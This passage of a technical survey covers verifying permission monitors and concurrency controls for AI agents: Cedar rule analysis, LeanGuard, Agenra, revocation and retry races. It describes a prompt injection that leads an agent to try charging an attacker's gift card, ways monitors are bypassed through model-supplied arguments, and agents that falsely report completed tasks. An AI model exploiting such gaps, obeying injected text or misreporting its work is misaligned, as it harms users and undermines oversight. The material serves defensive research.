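| No coordination | about 1.5 | 31.8 s | no |
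| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | 53.1 s | yes |
| Optimistic retry | 0.93 | 63.7 s | yes |
| Notification | 1.4 | 32.8 s | yes |

Locking caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial. Both agents typically began by reading many objects, which gave them shared locks on those objects, and then each needed to change something the other had locked. Optimistic retry caused 0.95 aborts per trial and used 1.83 times as many tokens as running the agents one at a time. Notification used 1.15 times as many.

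The disagreement comes partly from the baselines. Khan compares locking with no coordination, while *CoAgent* compares it with running one agent at a time. In *CoAgent*, locking took on average roughly 1.4 times as long as no coordination. In Khan's most contested workload, locking roughly doubled the time with Claude, from 10.5 to 21.4 seconds, so it slowed the agents at least as much there as in *CoAgent*.

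Transaction length explains most of the rest. Khan's transactions cover a single generation phase and a few memory cells, so a conflict wastes one output. In *CoAgent*, a transaction is a whole task that may begin by reading the entire cluster, so conflicts are more likely and each one can waste all of the agent's work. In the canary case, optimistic retry discarded about 32 seconds of work, while the notified agent needed 6.4 seconds to receive the change and repair its plan. The gap would presumably be larger for tasks that last hours, which *CoAgent* mentions but does not test.

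Khan's low figures also leave out some of the work. In one workload, both locking and validation discarded the reviewing agent's change in every session, and each session ended without it. In *CoAgent*, an agent that loses a conflict has to start again and finish its task. Khan also describes locking inconsistently, with conflicting operations dropped in one passage and waiting to retry in another. The measurements from the runs with added conflicts are a better guide to the overhead of validation because they include the repeated work.

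## Checking permission rules and the monitor that applies them

An agent that holds the right lock and has read the latest data can still delete a table it should never touch. The permission layer is meant to prevent this. If the rules judge each request on its own, an engineer can analyse the whole rule set as a logical formula, without modelling states or steps. If a decision also depends on earlier calls, as with a quota or a required order of steps, the engineer must also check the monitor, the program that records past calls and applies the rules to each new one.

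### Rules as logical formulas

Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed Cedar, an open-source language for writing permission rules. AWS customers have been able to use it to control agents since March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway intercepts each tool call and checks it against the rules before allowing it.

A Cedar request names a principal (who is acting), an action and a resource, and carries a context with further details, such as the arguments of the tool call. Each rule either permits or forbids the requests that match its conditions. Cedar denies everything by default, and a matching forbid rule always overrides a permit rule, as Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues explain in *Cedar* (2024). If *P*<sub>1</sub> to *P*<sub>*m*</sub> are the conditions of the permit rules and *F*<sub>1</sub> to *F*<sub>*n*</sub> those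 of the forbid rules, then

allow(*q*) = (*P*<sub>1</sub>(*q*) ∨ … ∨ *P*<sub>*m*</sub>(*q*)) ∧ ¬(*F*<sub>1</sub>(*q*) ∨ … ∨ *F*<sub>*n*</sub>(*q*))

for every request *q*. The order of the rules makes no difference.

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether agent A can ever delete the table `bookings` under these two rules:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"A", action, resource)
when { resource.owner == principal };

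forbid (principal, action == Action::"delete", resource)
when { resource.protected };
```

The first rule lets A do anything to tables that A owns, and the second stops everyone from deleting protected tables. To answer the question, the engineer fills in A, the delete action and `bookings`, and asks a solver for values that make the permit condition true and the forbid condition false:

owner(bookings) = A ∧ ¬protected(bookings)

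The application stores both values with the table. Neither rule fixes them, so the solver may choose them freely. It returns a counterexample in which A asks to delete `bookings`, a table that A owns and that nobody has marked as protected.

The engineer could add a third rule that unconditionally forbids A to delete `bookings`. The formula would then also require this rule not to match, but the rule matches every request by A to delete the table. No values would satisfy the formula, so A could not delete the table, whatever the stored data or other details of the request.

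Cedar's symbolic compiler produces such formulas automatically. It represents attributes and group memberships as functions with unknown values, so one formula covers every database that fits the application's declared data types. In tests by Cutler and colleagues, encoding and solving a question took 75 milliseconds on average.

However, the solver must not choose impossible values. In Cedar, a team can belong to another team, but membership cannot be circular. Without further conditions, the solver could make teams A and B members of each other and report a counterexample that can never occur. A general condition on all teams would exclude this, but solvers may fail to reach an answer for formulas that contain "for every". Cutler and colleagues instead add a finite list of conditions about particular users and groups.

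They describe the resulting translation as sound, complete and decidable. Soundness means that if the analysis finds no violation, none exists. Completeness means that every reported violation is possible, and decidability means that some procedure always reaches an answer. According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, the compiler's developers wrote it in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and proved soundness and completeness there. This is possible because Cedar has no general loops and its rules cannot change data.

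Cutler and colleagues also modeled Cedar's decision procedure in Lean. They proved that Cedar always denies a request that matches a forbid rule and never allows one without a matching permit rule. The work exposed several bugs in the design. The engine that makes the decisions in practice is a separate Rust program, which the developers test against the Lean model.

Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024). Ignoring a permit rule is cautious, but ignoring a forbid rule may allow a request that the rule was meant to block. Cedar's validator prevents most such errors by checking rules against the declared data types in advance, though a calculation can still exceed the largest number that Cedar can represent.

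A solver can also compare two versions of a rule set by searching for a request that only one of them allows. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a rule that permits discounts on orders of at least 50 units, except for limited-edition products. An edit restricts the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 units. Adding this condition loosens the rule because the exception now covers fewer orders, so an order of 73 limited-edition units now gets the discount. The same analysis finds rules that can never apply, such as one that requires a customer to be both a gold and a platinum member.

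The analysis doesn't establish that the values in a request are true. Another of AWS's examples forbids refunds for orders more than 90 days old, but takes the order date from the tool call's arguments, which the language model writes. If the model supplies a date later than the real one and within the last 90 days, the rule doesn't match and the refund goes through, unless the refund tool looks up the date itself. A customer's membership level is safer because Cedar takes it from a login token that the model cannot change.

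### Rules as automata

The first of the two rules for `bookings` allows A to do anything to its own tables, which may include removing the protection mark. A could remove the mark and then delete the table, and each request would comply with the rules when Cedar evaluated it. A solver would find the first step if someone thought to ask about it, but a model checker finds the whole sequence if `protected` is a variable in the model.

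*Security Property Verification by Transition Model* (Hu, 2025), a report for the US standards agency NIST, describes how to turn permission rules into finite-state machines. A rule that depends only on the current request needs just two states. The machine starts in "deny" and moves to "grant" if the request meets the rule's conditions. Other rules need more states because the decision depends on what happened earlier.

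| Kind of rule | Example | What the state must record |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Step 2 is possible only after step 1, and step 3 only after step 2 | The last completed step |
| Conflict of interest | If subject 1 has accessed an object, subject 2 may not | Who has accessed the object |
| N-person control | Access is possible only after more than *n* requests | The number of requests so far |

If two organisations must both approve an action, the combined automaton tracks both rule sets and grants a request only when both allow it.

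Hu states the required properties in temporal logic and checks them with NuSMV, another model checker. In one such logic, AG *p* means that *p* holds in every reachable state, that is, *p* is an invariant. AF *p* means that every run eventually reaches a state where *p* holds, and EF *p* means that at least one run does. EF is useful for permission rules because a monitor that denies everything satisfies every invariant about forbidden actions. Checking EF *done*, where *done* means that the agent has finished its task, would reveal whether the rules make the task impossible. Rules can do this by accident, for example if step 1 of a workflow requires step 3, which requires step 1.

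The NIST report contains a mistake that a model checker would catch. Its sample code is meant to limit how many users can access an object at once, but it admits a user unless the current count is greater than the limit. With a limit of one, the count after the first user enters is one. That is not greater than the limit, so the code admits a second user. The accompanying text gives the correct rule, which is to admit a user only if the count has not reached the limit.

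### A monitor with a memory

Cedar stores nothing between requests. The surrounding software can count an agent's earlier calls and supply the count as data, but the solver treats the count as one more unknown value. The solver doesn't check the code that updates the count or determine which values can occur.

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that keeps its own journal of earlier events. When an agent proposes a tool call, the monitor intercepts it, reads the relevant facts from the application's database, and evaluates the rules on the call, the facts and the journal. The rules are written in Lean and can refer to the last relevant event, any earlier event, or a condition that has held since some event. For example, a rule can require the agent to look up an order before changing it, or allow it to change each order only once.

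LeanGuard has permit and forbid rules like Cedar's, and also requirements, all of which must hold. Let *c* be the call together with the facts and the history, and let *P*, *R* and *F* be the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to it. LeanGuard admits the call exactly when

(∃*p* ∈ *P* : *p*(*c*)) ∧ (∀*r* ∈ *R* : *r*(*c*)) ∧ (∀*f* ∈ *F* : ¬*f*(*c*)) ∧ ErrorFree(*c*)

The last condition reverses Cedar's treatment of errors. If LeanGuard cannot evaluate a relevant rule, perhaps because data is missing, it denies the call.

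In one example, an agent is exchanging an item for a customer when a tool returns text with an injected instruction to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card. The agent tries to do so, but LeanGuard denies the call because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange. Adding a false claim that the customer has agreed wouldn't help the attacker, since LeanGuard accepts confirmations only from a trusted screen.

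Sankar and colleagues proved that every call LeanGuard allows satisfies the formula above, for every rule set and every history. The proof interprets the rules using a separate Lean library for temporal logic, so it does more than compare the program with itself. An agent therefore cannot cause a change that the rules deny, as long as the facts LeanGuard reads match the real state of the application and every tool call that matters passes through LeanGuard (complete mediation).

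### Forbidden calls, attacks and lost tasks

The researchers tested LeanGuard on 278 customer-service tasks with five Qwen models. Without a monitor, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that changed data and broke the formal rules. The true number may be higher, because the recorded runs do not show which changes the customers had approved. With LeanGuard, they carried out none. The researchers point out that this follows from the design, because LeanGuard blocks exactly the calls that the test counts.

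The effect on ordinary work was less predictable. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a monitor and 68.9% with one that only refused calls. When LeanGuard also named the violated rule and gave a hint, they completed 70.9%, which was not significantly different from the rate without a monitor.

In a second test, on a set of tasks and attacks called DTap, the downside was much greater. The agents were allowed to read the customer's own records and public data, but not to write anything.

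| | No monitor | LeanGuard, read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |

Much of this protection comes from the ban on writing. In travel, finance and legal work, direct attacks never succeeded, but the agents completed no ordinary tasks. Switching off every tool that writes would presumably have had much the same effect. Half of the ordinary tasks that agents solved only without the monitor were medical cases in which LeanGuard blocked the patient's registration.

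The telecom tasks are better evidence that a monitor can stop attacks without obstructing work, because they rarely require writes. The agents completed about 75% of them with or without LeanGuard, which reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 55.1% to 2.4%. A deployment that permits ordinary writes would probably fall between these results, but Sankar and colleagues did not test one on DTap.

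In all 289 attacks that succeeded despite LeanGuard, the monitor admitted no call that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's reply, such as a wrong bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis, which a permission layer that checks only tool calls cannot prevent.

### When a wider permission breaks a workflow

Rules that depend on history are harder to change safely than rules that depend only on the current request. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives an example with two objects, A and B, and a list of two permissions, the first allowing one deletion of B and the second one deletion of A. For each call, the monitor uses up the first permission in the list that matches.

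An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either object.

| Deletions requested | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Both allowed | Only A allowed |
| B, then A | Both allowed | Both allowed |
| A, then A again | Second refused | Both allowed |
| B, then B again | Second refused | Second refused |

After the change, deleting A uses up the widened permission. The remaining permission covers only A, so the agent can't delete B but can delete A a second time. By adding one object to a permission, the administrator has broken a legitimate workflow and allowed a forbidden one. Comparing only first requests would show no difference, because the agent can start by deleting either A or B under both versions.

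A better method of choosing which permission to use up would not always help. Suppose one single-use permission covers deleting A or B, another covers deleting A or C, and the agent's first call deletes A. Using up the first permission prevents the agent from deleting B later, and using up the second prevents it from deleting C. The right choice depends on the next call, which the agent hasn't made yet.

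Shivakumar and colleagues check whether a change preserves every sequence of calls that the old permissions allowed. Their system, Agenra, pairs the usage counters of the old permissions with those of the new ones. Lean checks that the starting counters are paired, and that whenever the old permissions can cover a call from paired counters, the new ones can too and the resulting counters are still paired. By induction, the new permissions allow every sequence that the old ones did. Some changes, such as raising a quota or adding a permission at the end of the list, always pass.

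The researchers tried this on 51 changes. Agenra certified none of the 30 that broke a workflow, as expected, since the proofs rule out false certificates. It also certified all 21 that preserved every workflow, which is encouraging, but the researchers wrote the changes themselves and do not present them as a representative sample. Agenra also certified a real change in the app builder Dyad, which had raised its quota of free messages from five to ten. The model left out Dyad's refunds for failed messages and its timed quota resets.

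A certificate doesn't show that a change is safe, so a separate check has to establish that forbidden sequences remain impossible. For example, in an application that emails a report to one person, raising the sending quota from one to two preserves every workflow but also lets the agent send the report a second time if it obtains another approval.

The proofs also assume that the monitor handles one call at a time, from the permission check until it has processed the tool's result. Agenra enforces this with a lock. Several language models could still compute in parallel, but a slow tool would delay every agent that shares the monitor.

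The assumption matters because a quota is a shared counter. Suppose agents A and B share a quota of one email, and the monitor checks the quota in one step and records the use in another. This is the earlier counter model with the steps renamed. In the four schedules where both agents check before either use is recorded, both send an email. Agenra avoids this by checking the quota and recording the use before the tool runs, while the lock keeps other calls out. The use still counts if the tool fails, because the email may have gone out anyway.

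### Agents that create agents and pass on rights

The examples so far have a fixed set of agents, but many agent systems let one agent start others and give them some of its permissions. An engineer might then ask whether a right, such as deleting `bookings`, can ever reach an agent that should not have it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no algorithm can answer this question for every system.

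"Protection in Operating Systems" describes permissions as a table with a row for each subject (such as a user or an agent), a column for each object, and a set of rights in each cell. A system has a fixed list of commands. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes subjects and objects. A right leaks if some sequence of commands adds it to a cell that did not contain it before.

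The proof uses such a table to imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Each square of the tape becomes a subject. One right in the subject's own cell represents the symbol on that square, another marks the machine's position and state, and an "own" right links each subject to the next. Each of the machine's instructions becomes a command that checks and changes these rights. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject. If the right that represents the halting state appears nowhere at the start, it leaks if and only if the machine halts. Turing had already proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine halts, so none can decide whether an arbitrary right leaks.

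Several restrictions make the question decidable:

| Restriction | Consequence |
|---|---|
| No command creates subjects or objects | The table has finitely many possible contents, so a search can cover them all |
| Each command makes only one change | A leak, if possible, has a run of limited length |
| Commands never remove anything, and each checks at most one right | Decidable, as Harrison and Ruzzo later proved |
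| Rights spread only by the fixed rules of the take-grant model | Decidable in time proportional to the size of the system |
| Commands never remove anything, and each subject has a fixed type, with no circles in which types can create which | Decidable, as Sandhu proved in 1992 |

The first restriction is the easiest to apply to agents, since the software can limit their number in advance. The search may still be impractical, because five agents, 20 records and three kinds of right give 300 yes-or-no entries, and so up to 2<sup>300</sup> different tables. The second restriction is too severe for most systems, because a single command could not both start an agent and give it a permission. Sandhu's condition on types suits some teams of agents better. For example, it would let a coordinator create workers, as long as workers could create neither coordinators nor other workers.

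The theorem rules out a single method that can judge all systems, but many individual systems are easy to judge. If no command adds the right to delete, that right cannot leak, however many agents the system creates. Cedar's analysis is also decidable, because it covers a fixed set of rules and a single request, not the changes a sequence of requests can make.

### From written requirements to rules

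Organisations usually state their requirements in ordinary language, and language models can translate them into formal rules. AWS offers this translation for Cedar. Its software checks that the generated rules refer to real tools and arguments, and uses the symbolic analysis to find rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. These checks catch many mistakes, but a rule can pass them all and still not match the original requirement.

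Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, add a target for the finished rules to meet. A language model first translates each requirement into a short Cedar condition, and a reviewer (a person or another language model) approves or rejects it. AutoCedar then combines the approved conditions into floors, which describe requests that the rules must allow, and ceilings, which limit what they may allow. Only then does the language model write the complete rules. Cedar's solver checks that

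floors ⊆ allowed requests ⊆ ceilings

and returns a counterexample if they fail, which the language model uses to correct them.

In one example, members of a band and their producer may download the tracks of a new album, but nobody may download a track under embargo. When the researchers deleted the embargo rule, the solver found a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track. AutoCedar then sent the language model this counterexample with an instruction to make the rules stricter.

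Vatsa and colleagues tested AutoCedar on 200 written requirements with reference rules. AutoCedar's rules allowed exactly the same requests as the reference rules in 178 cases (89.0%). When the same language model wrote the rules directly, they matched the reference rules in this way in 132 cases (66.0%).

Of the other 22 AutoCedar runs, three did not finish. The remaining 19 produced rules that passed every check against their own target but did not match the reference, because the target was wrong. In 16 runs, the floors required access that the reference rules deny; in two, the ceilings excluded access that the reference rules allow; and one run had both faults.

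The solver's proofs were correct in all 19 cases, but they showed only that the rules met the target. In most of these cases, the faulty target forced the rules to be too permissive. The solver would have rejected the reference rules because they deny requests that the floors require them to allow. A formal check can therefore lead a language model away from the right answer if the target contains a mistake.

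The description of the data can cause a similar problem. If it records each user's role as plain text, such as "band member", a rule that gives band members access to an album admits the members of every band. The rule should check whether the user belongs to the band that made the album, which requires different data. Vatsa and colleagues note that no later check can detect this mistake, so the reviewer has to notice it. They have not yet evaluated AutoCedar with human reviewers. The test requirements were more explicit than real ones usually are, because a language model had written them from structured specifications.

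Generated rules can also be too strict. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) automatically translated a policy of 88 rules for agents that work with medical records into code. This covered more of the policy than an earlier project, which had implemented 23 of the rules by hand. But when tested on recorded runs, the generated rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent working on an ordinary task tried to change data.

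Mondl and colleagues interpret the high rate as a sign of broad coverage. But they did not measure how many tasks the agents could still complete, and a single rule against all changes would have blocked even more runs. Two of the most frequently violated rules required the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before writing. Because the runs were recorded, the agents could not respond to a refusal by taking these steps. A live test would show whether they can complete their tasks under these rules.

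## Checking permissions that change while an agent is acting

A permission can change after the permission layer has checked a call but before the call takes effect. An engineer who checks the permission and locking layers separately will miss faults in this check-to-use gap, because the lock model has no permissions that could be withdrawn and the solver's analysis of the rules doesn't represent the order of events.

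### A revoked permission and a successful write

The counter model with a lock needs one more variable, `perm`, the set of agents that may write. Both agents belong to it at the start. After reading, an agent now moves to "check", and an administrator can revoke a permission at any moment:

```
Check(a)  == /\ pc[a] = "check"
             /\ pc'   = [pc EXCEPT ![a] =
                          IF a \in perm THEN "write" ELSE "release"]
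             /\ UNCHANGED <<x, copy, lock, perm>>

Revoke(a) == /\ a \in perm
             /\ perm' = perm \ {a}
             /\ UNCHANGED <<x, pc, copy, lock>>
```

An agent that fails the check goes straight to "release", so it doesn't keep the lock. The property to check refers to both layers:

```
[][(x' # x) => (lock \in perm)]_vars
```

Whenever `x` changes, the agent that holds the lock must have permission to write. A shortest counterexample has five steps:

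```
Start                     x = 0   lock: free   perm: A, B
A takes the lock          x = 0   lock: A      perm: A, B
A reads 0                 x = 0   lock: A      perm: A, B
A passes the check        x = 0   lock: A      perm: A, B
A loses its permission    x = 0   lock: A      perm: B
A writes 0 + 1            x = 1   lock: A      perm: B
```

Each layer meets its own specification. Only one agent held the lock, and no update was lost. Every write was checked, and the check allowed a call that the table permitted at that moment. The lock doesn't stop the administrator from changing `perm` after the check, because it protects only `x` and the administrator never takes it.

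A version check on a record doesn't detect that an agent has lost its approval to act. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gives the example of an agent that prepares a software deployment and then loses its only approval. The software hasn't changed, so the version check passes and the deployment succeeds. A published security advisory describes a similar fault in the agent platform OpenClaw, which ran a queued action even though the policy had become stricter since the action was approved.

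The gap between checking a permission and running the call may last only milliseconds if the software checks each call just before running it. The gap is much longer if a person has to approve the call, or if the agent looks up its approval before the generation phase. According to Santos-Grueiro, LangChain, a framework for building agents, runs approved calls without rechecking the approval or outside data.

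### Three repairs

The most direct repair is to check the permission and write the record in one transaction. In the model, a single step replaces `Check` and `Write`:

```
CheckAndWrite(a) == /\ pc[a] = "check"
                    /\ x'  = IF a \in perm THEN copy[a] + 1 ELSE x
                    /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![a] = "release"]
                    /\ UNCHANGED <<copy, lock, perm>>
```

This assumes that one store can read the permission table and change the record atomically, and that every write goes through that store. The check adds little delay. Santos-Grueiro's version, which also checks signed evidence from several services, took on average less than a millisecond longer than a simpler authorizer, on a path of about 50 milliseconds. Wasted work is a bigger problem, because an agent may compute for minutes before learning that its permission was revoked. An extra check before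 the generation phase can prevent some of that waste, but the final check is still necessary.

The transaction must also take all its evidence from the same approval. In another of Santos-Grueiro's examples, approval 3 is still valid but covers version 7 of a ticket, while approval 4 covers the current version 8 but has been revoked. If software checks separately whether any approval is valid and whether any approval matches the current version, both checks pass, although no valid approval covers version 8.

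Often the permission table and the record belong to different services, which cannot share a transaction. In that case, Santos-Grueiro's approval service issues a reservation for one exact write, and the data store uses up the reservation in the same step as the write. The reservation expires after a short time, but until then it remains valid even if someone revokes the underlying approval. If it lasts τ seconds and each clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the write can happen at most τ + 2ε seconds after the service issues the reservation.

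A short reservation makes revocation faster but causes more refusals. In one test, 16 workers shared a client program that took a median of 342 milliseconds to use a reservation. Almost no writes succeeded with a limit of 100 milliseconds, even on separate records, but all of them succeeded with a limit of ten seconds. When each worker had its own process, over 95% of writes succeeded within the 100-millisecond limit.

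Another repair adds the condition `lock # a` to `Revoke(a)`, so that revocation waits until the agent releases the lock. The permission then can't change between A's check and its write. But the administrator may wait for a whole generation phase, and an agent under an attacker's control could delay its own revocation by holding the lock. The agent could also release the lock and immediately retake it, so the lock layer should refuse it new locks while a revocation is waiting.

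This repair requires the lock to stay in place until the write finishes. If the lock is a lease, it can expire after A passes the check, the administrator can then revoke the permission, and A can still write. Even fencing tokens on reads and writes don't prevent this, because the store rejects A's token only after it has received a later one. To prevent it, the administrator would also have to take a lease and present its token to the store before revoking the permission.

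The third repair gives each agent's permission a version number, which the store compares at the write:

```
in Check(a):    pseen' = [pseen EXCEPT ![a] = pver[a]]
in Revoke(a):   pver'  = [pver EXCEPT ![a] = pver[a] + 1]
in Write(a):    pseen[a] = pver[a]
```

The model also needs a step that sends an agent with an outdated number to "release". Revocation doesn't have to wait, and the store doesn't have to evaluate any rules. But the store must have the new number when the revocation takes effect. If the number arrives later from another service, the gap is still there.

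The store also rejects some harmless writes. If an administrator revokes a permission and then grants it again, the version number changes and the agent needs a new check. A single version number for the whole table would reject more of them, because revoking B's permission would also stop A's write. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, service-wide counters blocked nine legitimate cases that narrower version numbers allowed.

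### What "revoked" means for an action under way

For a single store, the clearest definition is that a revocation takes effect at one point in the store's order of events. Writes before that point remain in place, and the store rejects all later writes that depend on the permission. Any refund or correction for an earlier write is a separate action.

When a task spans several stores, there is no single point where revoking its permissions stops all of its work. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that has left a message in a queue and a reservation with an outside service. Even after the controller cancels the task, revokes its token and detects that its process has exited, a remote worker can still take the message from the queue and complete the reservation.

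Zhu and Wang therefore split revocation into two stages. A central record first blocks new permissions under the old authority. Each store then sets up a fence, a point after which it accepts nothing that depends on that authority. Revocation is complete when every store has its fence and the software has accounted for everything accepted earlier, including messages in transit. If information is missing, the result is "indeterminate", and a timeout never counts as success. In their tests, a late action succeeded in all three runs without fences and in none of the four with them.

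Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when an administrator relies on an acknowledgement instead. Their system had eight gateways that checked tool calls, and two receivers that each passed revocations to four gateways. The researchers blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways. The receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its gateways let through all 112 calls they handled, out of 225 in total. The same thing happened in all 30 repetitions and on a second set of machines. The experiment shows that the administrator needs confirmation from the gateways, not just from the receiver. The proportion of calls let through reflects how the researchers had divided the calls, so it doesn't measure how often revocations fail in practice.

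### One approval and two agents

A one-use approval is in effect a quota of one, so it is open to the same race as the shared email quota. The steps match those of a lost update:

| Lost update | One-use approval |
|---|---|
| A reads 0 | A finds 0 uses |
| B reads 0 | B finds 0 uses |
| A writes 1 | A acts and records 1 use |
| B writes 1 | B acts and records 1 use |
| Two additions, but the counter is 1 | Two actions, but the record shows 1 use |

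The repair is to check and consume the approval in one step:

```
Consume(a, p) == /\ pc[a] = "approve"
                 /\ ~used[p]
                 /\ used' = [used EXCEPT ![p] = TRUE]
                 /\ pc'   = [pc EXCEPT ![a] = "act"]
                 /\ UNCHANGED <<x, copy, lock, perm>>
```

Databases can check an approval and mark it as used in one step with compare-and-swap, an operation that changes a value only if it still matches the expected one. *Faramesh* (2026), which presents a control layer for agents, reports a test in which 64 concurrent workers sent a million duplicate requests and no action ran twice. The record of used approvals must also survive a restart, as it does in *PACE* (2026), or a crash would make those approvals valid again.

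Making each approval single-use doesn't prevent repeated actions if the agent can get another approval for the same decision. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a user who confirms one $500 transfer. The transfer succeeds but the reply is lost, so the agent requests it again. The software issues a new single-use token, and the agent transfers another $500. In 10,152 simulated runs where the outcome was uncertain, agents repeated an equivalent request 39.8% of the time. The rate was 58% when an acknowledgement was lost and 46% after a timeout.

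The proposed remedy is to keep one permanent record for each combination of user confirmation and exact action. A repeated request returns the existing record instead of creating a new token. This works only if the system recognises equivalent requests even when the agent words them differently. In a separate test, simple comparison missed 13.9% of equivalent calls, while rules written for each tool missed 0.9%.

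### Retries after a timeout

If the software acts before consuming the approval and crashes between the two steps, the approval still looks unused and the action may happen twice. If it consumes the approval first, a crash between the steps may mean the action never happens.

Xu and colleagues solve this by reserving before acting. The software moves the record from "issued" to "prepared" and creates an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same on every retry. It sends the key with the action and marks the record "committed" when the tool confirms the action. After a crash, the software finds the prepared record and tries again with the same key. If the tool has already carried out the action, it returns the original result.

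In this design, an administrator can revoke an approval only while it is "issued". Once the approval is "prepared", the action may go ahead. The permission property therefore has to require that the approval is valid when it is prepared, not when the agent writes.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking whether the first attempt worked before trying again is not enough to stop an agent from repeating an action. Suppose a request times out. It may have been lost, or it may still be on its way and take effect δ seconds later. If the agent always finishes the task within *T* seconds when the request is lost, it must resend the request within that time. Let λ be the delay before a change becomes visible to the agent. If δ > *T* + λ, the agent sees the same thing in both cases, so it also resends when the first request is still on its way, and the action happens twice.

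Waiting longer works only if the agent knows the maximum delay. An idempotency key lets the agent retry safely without knowing that delay, provided the service carries out the request for each key at most once.

Li tested nine language models in 25,930 simulated episodes. The strongest models repeated an action in 0.5% of episodes when checking could show that it had succeeded, but in 56% when the first request was still on its way. Across the models, offering keys on every write reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so its report is a poor way to detect duplicates.

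A retry can also arrive after a revocation. The store should first look for a result saved under the key and return it if there is one, since returning it changes no data. If there is none, the store should check the permission, carry out the write and save the result in one transaction. If it checked the permission first, it would reject the retry of a write that had already succeeded, and the agent might conclude that the write had never happened. The store should also reject a key that is reused with different arguments.

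An example in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* follows these rules. An employee asks an agent to request access to a dashboard. An identical retry returns the original tracking number, and a request for another dashboard needs a new confirmation. Before granting access, the software rechecks that the employee is eligible and the approver still has authority.

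### The OpenClaw models

OpenClaw lets people use chat messages to direct agents that can run commands on connected computers. OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)* describes TLA+ models for the system's most sensitive functions.

| Function | Main claims |
|---|---|
| Command execution | A command must be on an approved list and, where the settings require it, have a live approval that nobody can reuse |
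| Pairing requests, which control who may send direct messages | Requests expire, and their number stays below a limit |
| Session isolation | Messages from different people stay in separate sessions unless the settings combine them |
| Gateway exposure | A password or token keeps out unauthenticated attackers when the gateway accepts outside connections |
| Group chats | An unauthorised command cannot bypass the rule that users must mention the agent |

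The documentation lists 18 checks that should pass and 17 that should fail. The failing ones use negative models, which each contain a deliberate bug. In one, the software checks the limit on pairing requests and adds the new request in separate steps, so simultaneous requests can exceed the limit. The corrected model does both in one step. If TLC failed to find the bug in the negative model, the engineer would know that the property or the model was too weak to detect it.

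Other models cover requests renewed at the same time and messages that arrive twice. None of the listed races involves someone withdrawing an approval between the check and the command.

OpenClaw states that the models don't verify the full program, that the code may no longer match them, and that the results hold only within the models' bounds and assumptions. The results are also hard to confirm because the repository containing the models is no longer public. An earlier version of the documentation said that sessions were isolated by default, but the current version says that all of an owner's direct messages share a session by default. Both versions list the same check for this claim, and outsiders can't see whether the model changed.

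OpenClaw's running code has had check-to-use faults. OSV's *CVE-2026-43529* (2026) describes one that let an attacker swap a script file during the validation that OpenClaw does before running it. Version 2026.4.10 fixed the fault. Thirteen of the 17 advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected from three agent products also concern OpenClaw. In 12 of the 17, the approval had never covered the action that the software carried out, for example because the screen had hidden some of a command's arguments. Nothing changed after the approval in these cases, so they were not races.

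### Studies of check-to-use gaps in agents

Research on these gaps in agents is recent and defines them broadly, including cases where the agent itself checks some data and then acts on it. The literature review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) found only two studies devoted to these gaps.

The first was by Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*. They took 66 tasks with at least two tool calls from an existing collection, covering banking, travel and office work, and judged by hand that 56 had a possible check-to-use gap. This doesn't mean that 56 attacks succeeded, only that a later call relied on something an earlier one had read. They then tried three defences with GPT-4o:

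| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| Watching for risky pairs of tool calls | Detected 25% of vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans |
| Combining two tool calls into one | The gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

Together, the defences reduced the share of runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8% and shortened the gap between check and use by 95%. Lilienthal and Hong describe the combined calls as atomic, but a gap of 0.07 seconds remains, so a model checker would still find the fault.

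The second study, *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested ten agents that operate web browsers. In one of the 14 cases, the agent may buy a ticket for up to $600, but the price rises from $500 to $700 while the language model is computing. All ten agents failed this case. Three withstood changes in page layout because they selected buttons by identity instead of by screen position, but none withstood price changes or expiring codes.

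A warning in the prompt made no measurable difference. Software that checked for page changes just before each action stopped every fault in the tests and shortened the gap between checking the page and acting from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds. However, it also stops the agent when a harmless advertisement reloads. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the check is not atomic, and suggest that browsers should accept an action together with a condition, then check the condition and perform the action as a single step.

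Santos-Grueiro studied permissions more directly, with 18 tasks in which an approval or one of its conditions changed before the agent finished. The instructions told the agents to write only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how often the agents completed the task without valid authority when the store didn't check for it.

| Language model | No notice of the change | Notice of the change |
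|---|---|---|
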